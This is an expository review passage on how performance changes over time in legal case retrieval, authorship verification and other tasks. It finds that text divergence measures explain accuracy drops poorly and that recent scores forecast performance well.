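*ABAI at COLIEE 2026 Task 1* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to retrieve relevant legal cases. The entry's F1 score was 0.13 lower on the official test than in cross-validation. To check whether the queries had shifted, the team measured how close each query was to its five nearest training queries. With one embedding model, the average similarity was 0.798 for both training and test queries, and with another, the test queries were slightly closer to the training set. These comparisons of query text did not explain the drop, and holding out different periods of the training data changed the score by only 0.022.

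Time can also make a task harder without making the training text less relevant. *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026) tested whether models could tell if two texts had the same author. On reviews, F1 fell from 0.90 for texts written within a year of each other to 0.69 for texts 9 to 10 years apart. This time gap is between the two texts being compared, not between training and test data. When the researchers held out whole eras from training, performance followed no consistent chronological pattern.

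Performance can rise on later text. Thomas and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-5.6 were worse at predicting scientific citations for more recent papers, but better at answering questions about more recent news articles. In both cases, the newer text would diverge more from older text.

The size of a drop also depends on the model. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compared neural networks on photographs, product reviews and scientific abstracts from different years. Models that relied on small, highly distinctive features were the most accurate on data from the period they were trained on, but deteriorated fastest. Pretrained encoders with frozen weights were less accurate at first but deteriorated more slowly. A divergence computed from the text alone is the same for all these models, so it can't predict which will deteriorate most slowly.

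For a model already in use, recent scores are a strong baseline for predicting performance. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models and variants on 12 dated datasets. Predicting each year's score from the average of all earlier years gave an error of 3.1 points, while reusing the previous year's score gave 2.0 and a dedicated time-series model gave 1.9. These forecasts need labelled results from earlier years but no divergence measurements. Where such results exist, a divergence is useful only if it improves on these forecasts.
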